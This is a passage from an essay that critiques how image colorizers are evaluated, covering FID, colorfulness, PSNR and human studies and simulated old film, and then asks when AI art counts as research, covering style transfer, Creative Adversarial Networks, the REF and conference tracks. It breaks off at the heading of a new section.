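Suppose nine tenths of a picture is road and cloud, 5 units from gray, and the rest is a red bus, 80 units from gray. A program that leaves everything gray has an average error of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80 = 12.5 and scores 91.7. Another program leaves the road and cloud gray but paints the bus a yellow as vivid as the red and a quarter of the way around the color circle from it, which is about 113 units away. Its average error is 15.8 and it scores only 89.5, although most people would prefer its picture.

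The reweighted score counts each pixel in inverse proportion to how common its color is, so the bus counts much more than the road. The full version scores best on this measure, but Zhang and colleagues trained it with similar weights, so its lead mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

For the third score, they ran the colorized pictures through a VGG network trained to name objects in real color photographs. This score favors colors that help identify an object, such as yellow on a school bus. The classifier was right on 68.3% of the original photographs and 52.7% of the gray ones. It was less accurate on Dahl's colorized pictures than on the gray ones. Retraining the classifier on gray pictures raised its accuracy to 63.5%, higher than any colorizer did, so there is no need to colorize gray photographs just to recognize the objects in them.

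Pixel accuracy ranks all the networks except the full version in the same order as the human test, although the gaps between neighbors in that test are small enough to be due to chance. It misjudged the full version, the only network that gave extra weight to rare colors. A metric can thus work well on existing methods and still misjudge a new one that differs from them in an important way.

### FID and colorfulness

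Many later papers report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which does not compare a colorized picture with its own original. It uses Inception, a network trained to recognize objects, to turn every picture into a list of numbers called features. It then compares the statistics of the features for a whole set of real photographs with those for a whole set of colorized ones:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

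Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If a feature averages 5 in real photographs with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 in colorized ones with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

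FID suits a task with many right answers. A program that colors everything dully will usually get a worse FID because its pictures vary too little, but a program that paints a red car green will not necessarily get a worse one. FID therefore can't show whether any particular car has its true color. If a program swapped the colors of all the red and green cars in a large collection, the statistics that FID compares might hardly change.

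FID also depends on how researchers prepare the pictures. *Language-based Image Colorization* (Li, Yang and Liu, 2025) reports an FID of 12.18 for the colorizer BigColor on the first 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs, while *Beyond Fixed Luminance* reports 7.76 on the same photographs. Another colorizer, UniColor, scored about 9.7 in both papers, so BigColor ranks below UniColor in the first paper and above it in the second. Li and colleagues resized all the results and replaced their lightness with that of the gray input, which may explain some of the difference. A researcher who copies a competitor's FID from another paper could easily mistake a difference in procedure for a difference between colorizers.

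Because dull color was the classic fault, researchers also report colorfulness. The usual formula starts from the red, green and blue values of each pixel, takes *rg* = R − G and *yb* = ½(R + G) − B, and combines their standard deviations and means over the picture:

colorfulness = √(σ²_rg + σ²_yb) + 0.3 √(μ²_rg + μ²_yb).

A gray photograph scores 0. If a program adds only a stain of pure red, (255, 0, 0), over 5% of the area, the first term is about 62 and the second about 4, totaling 66. That is higher than the average for real photographs in one of the sets used by Li and colleagues, which is about 43. Li and colleagues also show actual examples of high scores that come from red skies, blue ghosting and excessive saturation.

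They also asked 31 volunteers to choose the best results for 40 photographs from that set. The table compares the votes with the automatic scores for five colorizers built on Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model. They developed Color-Turbo, which appears twice.

| Colorizer | Share of all votes | Colorfulness | FID | Hue-invariant FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color-Turbo, standard setting | 14.9% | 33.9 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
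| L-CAD | 11.9% | 38.6 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Color-Turbo, more colorful setting | 10.2% | 40.9 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| COCO-LC | 9.2% | 59.0 | 16.8 | 11.5 |
| ControlNet-color | 7.3% | 51.8 | 15.4 | 12.3 |

The volunteers' favorite was the least colorful of the five, and duller than real photographs. The last column is a metric that Li and colleagues propose. It scales the saturation of the colorized pictures to bring their colorfulness as close as possible to the originals', then computes FID. Despite its name, it doesn't adjust hue. They report that, for diffusion methods, it matches people's preferences better than ordinary FID does. The opposite seems true in these five rows. The three colorizers with the most votes have the three best ordinary FID scores, but the favorite ranks fourth on the new metric. With 40 photographs and five rows, neither result is strong.

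### Comparing the metrics with human ratings

A common alternative to FID is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which restates the average squared error on a logarithmic scale so that higher is better. Ballester, Bugeau and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Different Losses for Deep Learning Image Colorization*, show how far the two can diverge. They trained one network design with five losses in two color spaces and tested the ten resulting colorizers on about 40,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. One of the losses was LPIPS, which compares the features of two pictures in a pretrained network. Four of the ten results are enough to show the problem:

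| Training loss | Color space | PSNR (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Lab | 22.47 | 3.22 |
| Squared error | Lab | 22.33 | 8.15 |
| Adversarial and squared error | RGB | 21.87 | 15.48 |
| Adversarial and LPIPS | RGB | 21.68 | 2.67 |

Of the ten networks, the two with the lowest PSNR have almost equal PSNR scores, but one has the best FID and the other the worst. A researcher who reported only PSNR would therefore judge both to be poor colorizers and miss the large difference in their FID.

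The networks trained on LPIPS had the best FIDs, and Ballester and colleagues point out that this loss and this metric are closely related. As with the reweighted accuracy of 2016, a network did well on a score that resembled its training goal. Training on squared error, however, did not give the lowest squared error. Ballester and colleagues warn that many of the differences in their results could lie within the margin of error. They conclude that the loss matters little and that researchers should concentrate on network design. But they did not include the color-bin loss of 2016, and they tested only one network design, so their experiment can't show that researchers should concentrate on design.

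A more direct way to judge a metric is to compare it with human ratings picture by picture. In *MCIQA-2K*, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned 400 COCO photographs gray and colorized each with five programs, including the 2016 network of Zhang and colleagues. Sixteen people rated all 2,000 results from 1 to 5 on how well color stayed within edges, how sensible the objects' colors were, and how natural the picture looked overall. They saw the gray version beside the colorized one, but not the original. The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.76 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

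The figures below are rank correlations between each metric and the average human rating. A value of 1 means the pictures have the same order under both, and 0 means no relation. The sign for LPIPS is reversed because lower LPIPS is better.

| Metric | Smearing | Sensible colors | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| SSIM | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| LPIPS | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
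| QualiClip | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| MCIQA | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Colorization papers have reported it for years, yet here it has practically no relation to what people thought of the colors, probably because the gray input already supplies most of the structure. PSNR and LPIPS are moderately useful, PSNR mostly for measuring smearing. Of the existing metrics, QualiClip, which scores a picture without the original, best matches people's judgments of naturalness.

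Zhuang and colleagues built MCIQA, a set of three predictors, one for each quality. They trained it on four fifths of the photographs and tested it on the rest. No photograph was used for both training and testing, but both used results from the same five colorizers. None of the five is a diffusion model or a general image editor, and none of the inputs is an archive photograph. MCIQA may therefore do much worse on a newer program's mistakes. FID cannot be included in such a comparison because it gives one score to a whole set of pictures.

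### Photographs on old film

All these tests start from modern color photographs that researchers have turned gray. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2016 that real black-and-white photographs are statistically quite different from these. They ran their network on pictures by Ansel Adams and Dorothea Lange and on a 1936 photograph of a thylacine, a now-extinct marsupial. They thought the colors looked good but had no original colors to check them against.

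One difference between old and modern photographs affects color directly. Early orthochromatic film registered blue and green light but not red. In *Beyond Fixed Luminance*, which appeared in August 2026, Maheshwari, Ali and Balasubramanian compare the standard conversion with a simple imitation of such film:

standard gray = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

old-film gray = (G + B) / 2

The standard formula converts a red patch with RGB values (200, 30, 40) to a gray value of 59.8 + 17.6 + 4.6, or about 82, while the imitation of old film gives 35. A blue sky of (100, 150, 220) becomes lighter instead, going from 143 to 185. Gray objects stay the same.

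Most colorizers cannot undo this, even if they correctly recognize a bright red fire extinguisher, because they copy the lightness from the input. Any color they give the red patch has to be about as dark as a gray of 35. If the program keeps the proportions of red, green and blue, the result is roughly (85, 13, 17), a dark maroon.

On a standard benchmark, copying the lightness of the input helps. The gray input is made from the color original, so its lightness is already right and the network has less to predict. Some test procedures also undo any correction to the lightness. Li and colleagues, for example, replaced the lightness of every result with that of the input before scoring it. If a program had rightly brightened a red dress in an old photograph, this step would have darkened it again.

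The adapted image editor of Maheshwari and colleagues instead produces all three color values. They trained it on both kinds of gray, then tested it and five published colorizers on both. These are the FIDs on two sets of 5,000 photographs:

| Colorizer | COCO, standard gray | COCO, simulated old film | ImageNet, standard gray | ImageNet, simulated old film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDColor | 7.06 | 10.15 | 5.51 | 8.74 |
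| Adapted image editor | 8.73 | 10.67 | 7.03 | 7.91 |
| COCO-LC | 8.94 | 10.45 | 9.73 | 11.88 |
| BigColor | 9.93 | 14.78 | 7.76 | 11.62 |
| UniColor | 11.10 | 15.22 | 9.64 | 13.01 |
| DISCO | 15.66 | 17.77 | 11.62 | 14.06 |

All six programs do worse on simulated old film. DDColor, a specialist colorizer from 2023, is the best of them on ordinary gray, but its FID on COCO rises by 44% on the simulated film. Its average colorfulness falls from 44 to 36, as one would expect if reds turn dark. A paper that reported only the usual benchmark would not show this weakness and would rank the adapted editor below DDColor.

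The evidence for the new method is weaker than the arithmetic behind the diagnosis. On simulated old film, the adapted editor scores best on ImageNet, but on COCO, DDColor stays slightly ahead and COCO-LC's score worsens less than the adapted editor's. The winner on COCO also depends on which network supplies the features. With DINOv2, a newer network than Inception, the adapted editor scores 43.3 and DDColor 47.3 (lower is better).

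The adapted editor can change lightness, but it was also trained on simulated old film, and its prompt specifies which kind of gray the input has. The published colorizers had neither of these last two advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing lightness. Training DDColor on the same simulated film would show how much of the difference comes from the training alone, though DDColor still couldn't change lightness.

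Maheshwari and colleagues also asked 25 people whether they noticed artifacts such as bleeding or unnatural colors, and the adapted editor had the highest share of clean results. The study used the first five photographs from each of three datasets, each in two kinds of gray. Those 30 inputs cover only 15 different scenes, too few to show how the method does on photographs in general. Because the question was about visible flaws, a fire extinguisher in smooth dark maroon might pass, even though it has the fault the paper is about. Maheshwari and colleagues show example pictures for genuine old glass plates but give no scores, and they acknowledge that their formula leaves out fading, chemical decay and the harsher look of skin on such film.

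Almost everything in the remedy already existed. The image editor is FLUX.2-klein, a general model with about 4 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning technique is standard. The idea of simulating the film came from *Time-Travel Rephotography*, a 2021 project that restored old portraits and already distinguished several types of negative. The new part is the diagnosis that copying the lightness prevents ordinary colorizers from repairing such photographs, and that standard benchmarks hide this. Anyone can check the diagnosis with simple arithmetic on the red patch, regardless of the FID scores.

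### General image editors and specialist colorizers

If a lightly adapted editor can compete with programs built for colorization, an unadapted one might make those programs unnecessary. Two groups have tested Google's Nano Banana models, which edit pictures from written instructions, on repairing damaged or poor-quality photographs.

Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, compared the model with specialist programs on 14 tasks and 40 datasets, using simple prompts and no extra training. Its pictures often looked better than the specialists' but scored lower on metrics that compare a result with an original. In haze removal, the task closest to the question of color, the model often made colors too vivid and replaced overcast skies with typical bright blue ones.

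In April 2026, Sun, Yin and Dong compared Nano Banana 2 with four specialist programs in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* They did not test colorization as a task. Their material included old black-and-white photographs, but they counted it as an error when the model added color to a gray picture. Twenty people rated the results for 20 pictures from 0 to 5, and Nano Banana 2 had the highest average. Sun and colleagues observed that the raters preferred rich, sharp pictures and rarely objected to shifted colors or altered backgrounds.

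They also found that prompts without an instruction to stay faithful to the original produced an average of two serious content changes in 35 pictures, such as added objects. With the instruction, the average fell to 0.5. On difficult pictures, repeated runs with the same input sometimes gave the main object different colors.

These evaluations do not settle whether a general editor colorizes better than a specialist. *Beyond Fixed Luminance* offers more direct evidence, though for a much smaller editor, FLUX.2-klein. Before fine-tuning, the editor tended to alter what was in the picture. When Maheshwari and colleagues converted its results back to gray and compared them with the input, the structural similarity (SSIM) was only about 0.36, where 1 means identical. After fine-tuning, it was between 0.81 and 0.88. SSIM is a poor measure of color, but it suits this comparison because both pictures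 are gray. On ordinary gray inputs, the fine-tuned editor still had a worse FID than DDColor on all three datasets.

A specialist paper can therefore still offer something, but plausible color alone is no longer much of a contribution. The paper should include a current, carefully prompted general editor among its baselines and show what its own program does better. The program might preserve the content more reliably or handle a particular film. Speed can also be a good reason to use it. Color-Turbo takes about a third of a second per picture, at least 14 times faster than the other diffusion colorizers in the same benchmark. A new network that improves on DDColor by half a point of FID but has no such advantage would be hard to justify to someone who already has a general editor.

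### Matching the test to the purpose

How to evaluate a colorizer depends on what people want from it. A film studio or a family may only need a picture that looks right, so people should judge the results. The sample should be large and random, every colorizer should be tested on the same pictures, and each result should have an error margin. Ballester and colleagues call for a shared protocol because some groups now ask about naturalness and others about fakery or artifacts, so their figures can't be compared. Researchers could also see what to fix if smearing and wrong colors were rated separately.

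Some groups now use an AI model to judge colorization. *ColorFLUX* (2026), a paper on a program for coloring old photographs, argues that no single metric is sufficient and has a vision-language model rate six aspects, including richness, consistency and whether the colors make sense. This is cheap to run and more informative than one number. But the ratings are useful only to the extent that they agree with people's judgments, and researchers need to check that agreement on pictures from the colorizers they are comparing.

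An archive should test on its own kind of material, by simulating the film it holds, if the film type is known, and adding real photographs from the collection. *OmniVR* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides its benchmark for restoring archival film in this way. One part consists of clips that the researchers damaged themselves, so they can measure fidelity against the clean originals. The other consists of genuine old footage, which has no clean original but shows whether the method copes with real damage.

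People can't judge historical accuracy by looking at a colorized picture, so it needs different evidence. A picture can fool people because its colors are more typical than the true ones. For a historian, that picture is a failure, because it may hide an unusual color that the historian could have learned from.

Expert ratings are useful only if the experts judge the quality in question. For *Reviving Ancient Paintings via Poem* (2026), eight academic experts compared 12 methods of coloring 34 old paintings, without knowing which method had produced which result, and gave the new method 179 of 272 votes. They judged visual harmony, brushwork and how well the colors fitted. Such a vote can show that specialists find a result convincing, but it can't establish which pigments the painter used.

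Researchers can do better where physical evidence survives. *Understanding colors of Dufaycolor* (2025) reconstructs the colors of an early process that recorded scenes through a fine mosaic of colored filters. It uses measurements of those filters published between the 1930s and the 1950s. In sample images, the colors reconstructed from three of these sources differed by at most 1.2 units on average and never by more than 4.2, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Such reconstructions have a right answer because the film itself holds information about color.

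An ordinary black-and-white photograph doesn't record the colors of its subject, so they have to be established from outside evidence, such as a surviving uniform, a paint record or a description from the time. An evaluation for historical use could collect photographs with such evidence, withhold the evidence from the program, and count how often the program gets the documented colors right. It should also test whether the program's confidence matches its accuracy. If a network gives each of a group of coats a 90% chance of being blue, about nine in ten of them should have been blue.

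## When is AI art research?

If a colorizer paints a blue uniform brown, a surviving coat can show the mistake. A generated painting of a soldier who never existed has no original to match, so it can't be wrong in that way. Such a picture is part of research only if someone learned something that could have turned out otherwise. It is often unclear who learned what from AI art, partly because people use the term for at least four activities.

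### Four activities with one name

Four people might use the same image generator. An illustrator types prompts until she has twelve harbor scenes for a calendar. A programmer adds a control for moving one boat without changing the rest of the picture. A psychologist shows the scenes to visitors, with and without a label naming the software, and records how long they look. An artist trains the generator on thirty years of her own sketchbooks to find out which of her drawing habits it reproduces.

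| Activity | What it may add to knowledge | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Making a work with an existing model | Usually nothing beyond the work itself | There is no claim to test. |
| Building a tool for artists | A way to do something that artists could not do before, or could do only with great effort | An older tool does it as well, or the new one works only on the demonstration pictures. |
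| Running an experiment on images or viewers | A finding about pictures, networks or people | A control or a new sample gives a different result. |
| Artistic research | An insight that the artist reached by making the work and can pass on | The insight was already familiar, or the work does not support it. |

The calendar may be the best thing any of the four produces, but it is not research, for the same reason that colorizing a family album is not. The artist's project is the hardest to judge. Suppose she notices that every generated harbor has her heavy horizon line. If the line also appears after she trains the generator on a colleague's sketchbooks, it probably comes from the software rather than from her own drawing. She needs no training in psychology to make this check, and without it she has only an impression of where the line comes from.

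### Neural style transfer

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) presents a program that repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting. Its main example shows the riverfront in Tübingen, Germany, in the styles of Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. The paper's main finding is about neural networks, although the pictures look like the output of an amusing filter.

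The program uses VGG, the network for recognizing objects that several colorizers also borrowed. Each layer of VGG contains many filters, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position in the picture. Write *F*ᵢₖ for the response of filter *i* at position *k*. To see what a layer retains, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until that layer responded to it as it did to a photograph. With a low layer, they got the photograph back almost perfectly. With a high layer, the objects and their arrangement survived but the exact pixels did not. They therefore measured content in a fairly high layer:

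content loss = ½ Σ (*F*ᵢₖ − *P*ᵢₖ)²,

where *P* holds the photograph's responses and *F* those of the new picture.

For style they needed a description that ignores where things are. They took one from their own earlier work on textures, the Gram matrix:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ.

Each entry in the matrix multiplies the responses of two filters at every position and adds up the products. Suppose one filter responds to blue, another responds to curved strokes, and a painting has four positions. If blue curves fill positions 1 and 3, both filters respond (1, 0, 1, 0) and the entry is 2. If the blue curves move to positions 2 and 4, the entry is still 2. But if the blue is at positions 1 and 3 and the curves are at 2 and 4, the entry is 0, although the painting has as much blue and as many curves as before. The matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where they occur.

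The style loss for one layer compares the new picture's matrix *G* with the painting's matrix *A*:

*E* = Σ (*G*ᵢⱼ − *A*ᵢⱼ)² / (4*N*²*M*²),

where *N* is the number of filters and *M* the number of positions. Gatys and colleagues averaged this over five layers, from low to high, and combined the two aims:

total loss = α × content loss + β × style loss.

The program starts from noise again and changes the pixels to reduce the total, keeping the network fixed. A larger β gives a textured version of the painting with little of the riverfront left. A larger α keeps the riverfront recognizable but weakens the style.

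Nearly every part of Gatys and colleagues' method existed already, including the network, the texture description and the technique for rebuilding a picture from a layer's responses. They added the finding that one network holds content and style in forms that a program can manipulate separately. They qualified this by noting that usually no picture matches both the content and style targets perfectly. The paper has no table of scores and no human test. A few clear successes are enough to support a claim that something is possible, but they can't show how often the method fails.

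Gatys and colleagues also suggested that training a network to recognize objects might teach it to separate content from appearance, since it has to recognize a dog in any light. That explanation could be wrong, and He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) tested it in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* by running the procedure on a VGG network that had never been trained. Gatys's group had earlier tried to make textures with random weights and got only noise. He and colleagues suspected that some layers had outweighed others, so they balanced the layers' contributions automatically. Their untrained network then produced convincing style transfers and textures almost indistinguishable from those of the trained one.

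Object training therefore seems unnecessary for the style half of the method. The content half is less clear. He and colleagues measured content in a much lower layer, where even a trained network keeps nearly every pixel. They also found that all the convolutional layers of their untrained network, high ones included, preserved photographic detail. In the trained network the high layers lose it, which suggests that training does teach a network to keep the objects and drop the pixels. (The weights were not purely random either, since the researchers drew several sets for each layer and kept the one that best reproduced a picture of a monkey.)

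The exchange is ordinary science, although its results look like decorative art. *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) also used the finding, applying the same matrices to classify artworks by style, as Gatys and colleagues had suggested.

### Creative Adversarial Networks

In *CAN*, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) claimed that their program was creative, which Gatys and colleagues had not claimed of theirs. They started from a weakness of adversarial training, which rewards a generator for making pictures that pass as real paintings and so encourages only imitation. The psychologist Colin Martindale had argued that artists must keep making their work more stimulating because audiences get used to it, but only slightly more stimulating, because people dislike what is too strange. Elgammal and colleagues tried to turn this theory into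 a loss function.

They trained the second network, the discriminator, on 75,753 paintings in 25 labeled styles. It learned to judge whether a picture is art, meaning whether it resembles the training paintings, and which style it belongs to. The generator does well when the discriminator accepts its picture as art but can't place the style. In symbols, it minimizes

log(1 − *D*) − Σₖ [ (1/*K*) log *p*ₖ + (1 − 1/*K*) log(1 − *p*ₖ) ],

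where *D* is the probability that the picture is art, *p*ₖ the probability of style *k*, and *K* the number of styles, 25. The second part is smallest when every style gets a probability of 1/25, where it comes to about 4.2. If the discriminator is 90% sure that it sees Cubism and spreads the rest evenly, it rises to about 7.6.

To test the results, Elgammal and colleagues showed online workers 125 pictures from their network, 25 paintings by Abstract Expressionists, 25 works from the 2016 Art Basel fair, and pictures from an ordinary adversarial network trained on the same art. Ten people judged each picture. In the first survey, they said whether an artist or a computer had made it. In the second, they rated the picture on novelty and other qualities before answering the same question. A third survey used statements such as "I feel that it is communicating with me". Ratings ran from 1 to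 5.

| Pictures | "By an artist", first survey | "By an artist", second survey | Novelty | Communicates | Inspires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Adversarial Network | 53% | 75% | 3.27 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary adversarial network | 35% | 65% | 3.08 | not tested | not tested |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% | 3.03 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% | 2.69 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The generated images scored higher than the Art Basel works on every measure. Elgammal and colleagues had predicted the opposite for the third survey and, to their credit, said so. But their design made it easier for the generated images to outscore the Art Basel works. To avoid giving the answer away, they left out works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which removed some of the best evidence of a human artist. The Art Basel set was meant to represent art at the frontier of creativity, but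 six of its 25 works date from 1989 or earlier, including a Warhol from 1985.

The answers also depended heavily on the procedure. The figure for the same generated pictures rose from 53% to 75% between surveys. Elgammal and colleagues had expected a change, because they thought people would answer more carefully after looking at a picture for a while. The rise was larger than their network's lead over the ordinary network in either survey. That lead shrank from 18 points to 10 when they gave the ordinary network the same resolution as their own. Only 18 people took part in the first survey, each judging about 150 pictures on average, and a different 18 might have had different tastes.

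The third survey gives weaker support than its ranking suggests. On that scale 3 is neutral, so averages of 2.7 and 2.5 mean participants tended to disagree that the pictures communicated with them or inspired them. Elgammal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people "see these images as art". One of the statements also referred to "the artist's intentionality", which implied to participants that there was an artist.

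A fourth experiment came closest to testing the idea. Art history students compared pictures from the full network with pictures from a version that had learned the styles but was not rewarded for departing from them, which is an ablation of the new part of the loss. They found the full network's picture more novel in 59% of the pairs and more appealing in 60%, where 50% would mean no difference, but Elgammal and colleagues give no margin of error. The reduced version produced hazy portraits and landscapes while the full one produced abstractions, so the students may have been choosing between abstract and figurative pictures.

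Preference ratings can support a claim about what people like, but not about creativity, because people like many things that are not new. Asking viewers whether an artist or a computer made a picture has the same defect, and Elgammal and colleagues admit that a program that copied human art perfectly would score higher on this question. They adopt a definition of creative work as novel and influential, set influence aside as not relevant to the experiment, and use judged novelty as a substitute. But whether a picture is new depends on what already exists, which a casual viewer can't know. A better test would be to search the training paintings for the closest match to each generated picture and ask art historians, without telling them the picture's source, whether they know of a precedent.

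Researchers in computational creativity, the study of programs whose behavior people might call creative, also object to what they call "mere generation", in which a program produces artifacts but cannot judge them. Elgammal and colleagues report that Simon Colton proposed in 2008 that a creative system needs imagination, skill and the ability to assess its own work. They argue that their network has all three, and that the interaction between its two training signals provides the assessment. But the discriminator's standards come from the labels and the loss, and after training the generator can produce pictures without using the discriminator.

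Someone who wants measurable claims could still test whether a program can assess its own work. The program would reject half of its pictures, and historians would then look at all of them, mixed together, and guess which ones it kept. If their guesses match its choices no more often than chance, the program has no judgment that they would recognize.

*CAN* is research by the criteria in the OECD's manual because it has a hypothesis, an uncertain outcome and a method that others can repeat. It adds a way to push a generator away from known categories, but there is little evidence for creativity.

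### Do pictures need numbers?

Gatys and colleagues supported their main claim well without reporting any measurements, while Elgammal and colleagues ran four experiments and left their main claim largely unresolved. Hertzmann works on both computer graphics and art, and thinks computer vision reviewers are too attached to numbers. He recommends graphics researcher Maneesh Agrawala's rule that an evaluation should answer a question. There is no point in running an evaluation if everyone already knows the answer.

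Hertzmann's own example is GANSpace, a method for exploring and controlling image generators. The paper demonstrated it with many pictures and videos. Reviewers for one conference rejected the paper largely because it had no quantitative evaluation. By Hertzmann's account, they did not name a measure or a competing method, and no relevant one existed. Another conference accepted the paper the same year. In a second case, his group's method for estimating human movement produced more physically plausible motion, but its benchmark scores were no better. The benchmark's recorded "true" movements contained some of the errors that the method corrected.

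The history of graphics offers some support. In *The Curse of Performative User Studies*, Hertzmann (2023) notes that only two of the 138 papers in a collection of the field's most important work contain anything like a formal user study. A graphics paper can therefore be important without one. But the collection leaves out papers with attractive pictures that proved unimportant, so the count isn't evidence that reviewers could do without user studies. Hertzmann accepts that a study is a useful check when readers might suspect that a paper shows only its best results, and insists on standard benchmarks for problems with clear metrics, such as estimating depth.

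This argument is older than today's image generators. By 2002, researchers in non-photorealistic rendering, who write programs that imitate drawing, painting and illustration, counted evaluation among their grand challenges. Some favored user studies, and others favored the kind of appreciation that critics practice. A middle course is to list a style's requirements beforehand, such as hatching that follows the curve of a surface, and then check the pictures against the list. Researchers can then find that a program has failed without asking anyone which pictures they like.

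Hertzmann (2010), in *Non-Photorealistic Rendering and the Science of Art*, gave the field the larger purpose of helping to explain how artists make pictures and how viewers respond to them. Hertzmann (2024), in *Computer Graphics Research As Scientific Modeling of Pictures*, develops the idea by comparing graphics with physics. A physicist's simulation of water has to predict real quantities, but a graphics researcher's simulation may break the conservation of energy if the water looks right, because the researcher is trying to explain the picture. Although Hertzmann is the leading critic of routine measurement, the model case for this science of pictures is a measured study from 2008 of where people draw lines, which compared computer-generated line drawings with lines drawn by artists. It is also one of the two papers in the collection with a user study.

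Others in graphics trust pictures much less. *Image-free computer graphics* quotes a review in which Eugene d'Eon, a specialist in how light scatters beneath surfaces, wondered whether papers like the one under review still needed images. He wrote that careful plots show an approximation's accuracy much better than a few selected renderings. This argument is persuasive for scattered light, where theory supplies a right answer, but it doesn't apply to a picture in the style of Munch because there is no correct curve to compare it with.

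The two sides disagree less when the claim is specific. Pictures can show that a program is able to do something. Showing that it usually works requires a random sample of its results, and showing that it helps illustrators work faster requires timing them with and without it. Showing that viewers find the results moving requires asking enough viewers that one group's taste doesn't decide the outcome.

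### Artistic research

The research discussed so far is about pictures or the software that makes them. Proponents of artistic research go further and claim that making an artwork can itself be a method of inquiry, and that the artwork can be part of the result. British universities have had to decide what this means in practice because the Research Excellence Framework (REF) assesses their research and informs how about £2 billion of public money is distributed each year.

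REF 2029 (2025) defines research as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared". This includes generating images, performances and artifacts where these lead to new or substantially improved insights. Generating an image therefore counts as research only if the artist has investigated something, learned something new and shared what they learned.

A painting may not reveal the research behind it. *Submitting practice research outputs to REF2021*, a guide to the previous round, let universities add a 300-word statement and supporting material such as sketches or video. Assessors had to be able to find the question, the methods, the insights, and when and how the artist shared them. They then judged originality, significance and rigor. These tests are demanding, but the guide softened them by allowing the insights to be "findings, discoveries or creative outcomes".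 If a creative outcome counts as an insight, an artist could satisfy the definition of research simply by finishing the work.

Supporters think that making things yields knowledge that ordinary papers convey badly. Goldsmiths' *New reports set out plan for future of practice research* describes intuitive, embodied, tacit and sensory ways of knowing. A potter, for example, knows things about clay that are hard to put into words. In *Practice-based research*, Gauntlett argues that the REF definition suits creative practice as it stands, because it requires investigation, insight and communication without prescribing their form. He also argues that nobody can object to the definition, because the same words define all research. Bruce Brown declared on behalf of the funders as early as 2015 that the argument for practice research was won (White, 2015).

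The OECD's manual, by contrast, normally excludes artistic performance from R&D, on the grounds that artists look for new expression rather than new knowledge and that any knowledge that results can't readily be transferred. A related objection is that good art often supports several readings. If two visitors leave an installation with contradictory ideas about machines, and the artist endorses both, it is hard to say what knowledge the work produced.

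Gauntlett is right that the definition doesn't rule out any medium, but that doesn't show that a given artwork meets it. The OECD's objection applies to a work presented alone and has much less force when the artist explains what they learned by making it. A 2021 report by James Bulley and Özden Şahin, quoted in the University of Westminster's glossary *Practice research definitions*, calls such an explanation a "research narrative", which sets out the inquiry that emerges in the practice. Bulley and Şahin allow the work itself to embody the narrative, without a separate text. A separate text is safer, though, for a stranger who wants to check or reuse the insight. A potter may be unable to put a feel for clay into words but can still report that one glaze cracks above a certain temperature.

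Official acceptance has not made unusual formats common. Journal papers made up 62% of submissions to the 1996 assessment and 82% in 2021, according to *ARMA REF Forum Keynote Presentation Slides* (McKenna, 2026). These figures cover every discipline, so they show little about art schools. In November 2026, REF 2029 (2026) announced that all its main panels, from medicine to the arts, had agreed on shared criteria and quality definitions for the first time. Its final guidance lists practice research and creative digital artifacts as examples of research practices, in the same glossary as replication studies.

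### How conferences sort the work

Technical conferences have mostly avoided the question of when AI art is research by setting separate submission requirements for papers and artworks. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has run a Creative AI track since 2023. For the 2025 track, NeurIPS (2025) invited papers of two to six pages with original ideas or novel uses of AI for creativity, and published the accepted ones in the conference proceedings. Artists instead submitted a three-minute video and a description of up to three pages that explained the work, the role of AI in it and its relation to the year's theme, "Humanity".

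A year later the formats were almost the same, but NeurIPS's *Call For Creative AI 2026* made the track non-archival, so accepted papers no longer entered the proceedings. They appeared as posters in a session separate from the main conference and stayed available on the submission website. The same six-page paper, with the same findings, would have entered the proceedings a year earlier. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, for the main conference, listed "AI/ML for creatives" among its topics, beside robotics and neuroscience. An author with a new method for illustrators could therefore still aim for the proceedings, but had to compete with all the other main conference submissions.

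The ACM Creativity and Cognition conference sorts submissions in a similar way. For 2026, the conference sought papers that contribute knowledge about creativity, according to ISPR's *Call* (2025), a notice from the International Society for Presence Research. The conference's *Call for Papers, Pictorials, Artworks* has separate instructions for pictorials and for a curated exhibition on creativity as a means of change. The exhibition call also mentions using creativity to "enquire into issues", so an artwork there could be research, or equally a way to raise awareness.

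Neither NeurIPS call required artists to report a finding. Selection for the conference's large screens therefore shows that the selectors thought a work was innovative or relevant, but not whether it is research.

### Testing an artwork: *Assembloid Agency*

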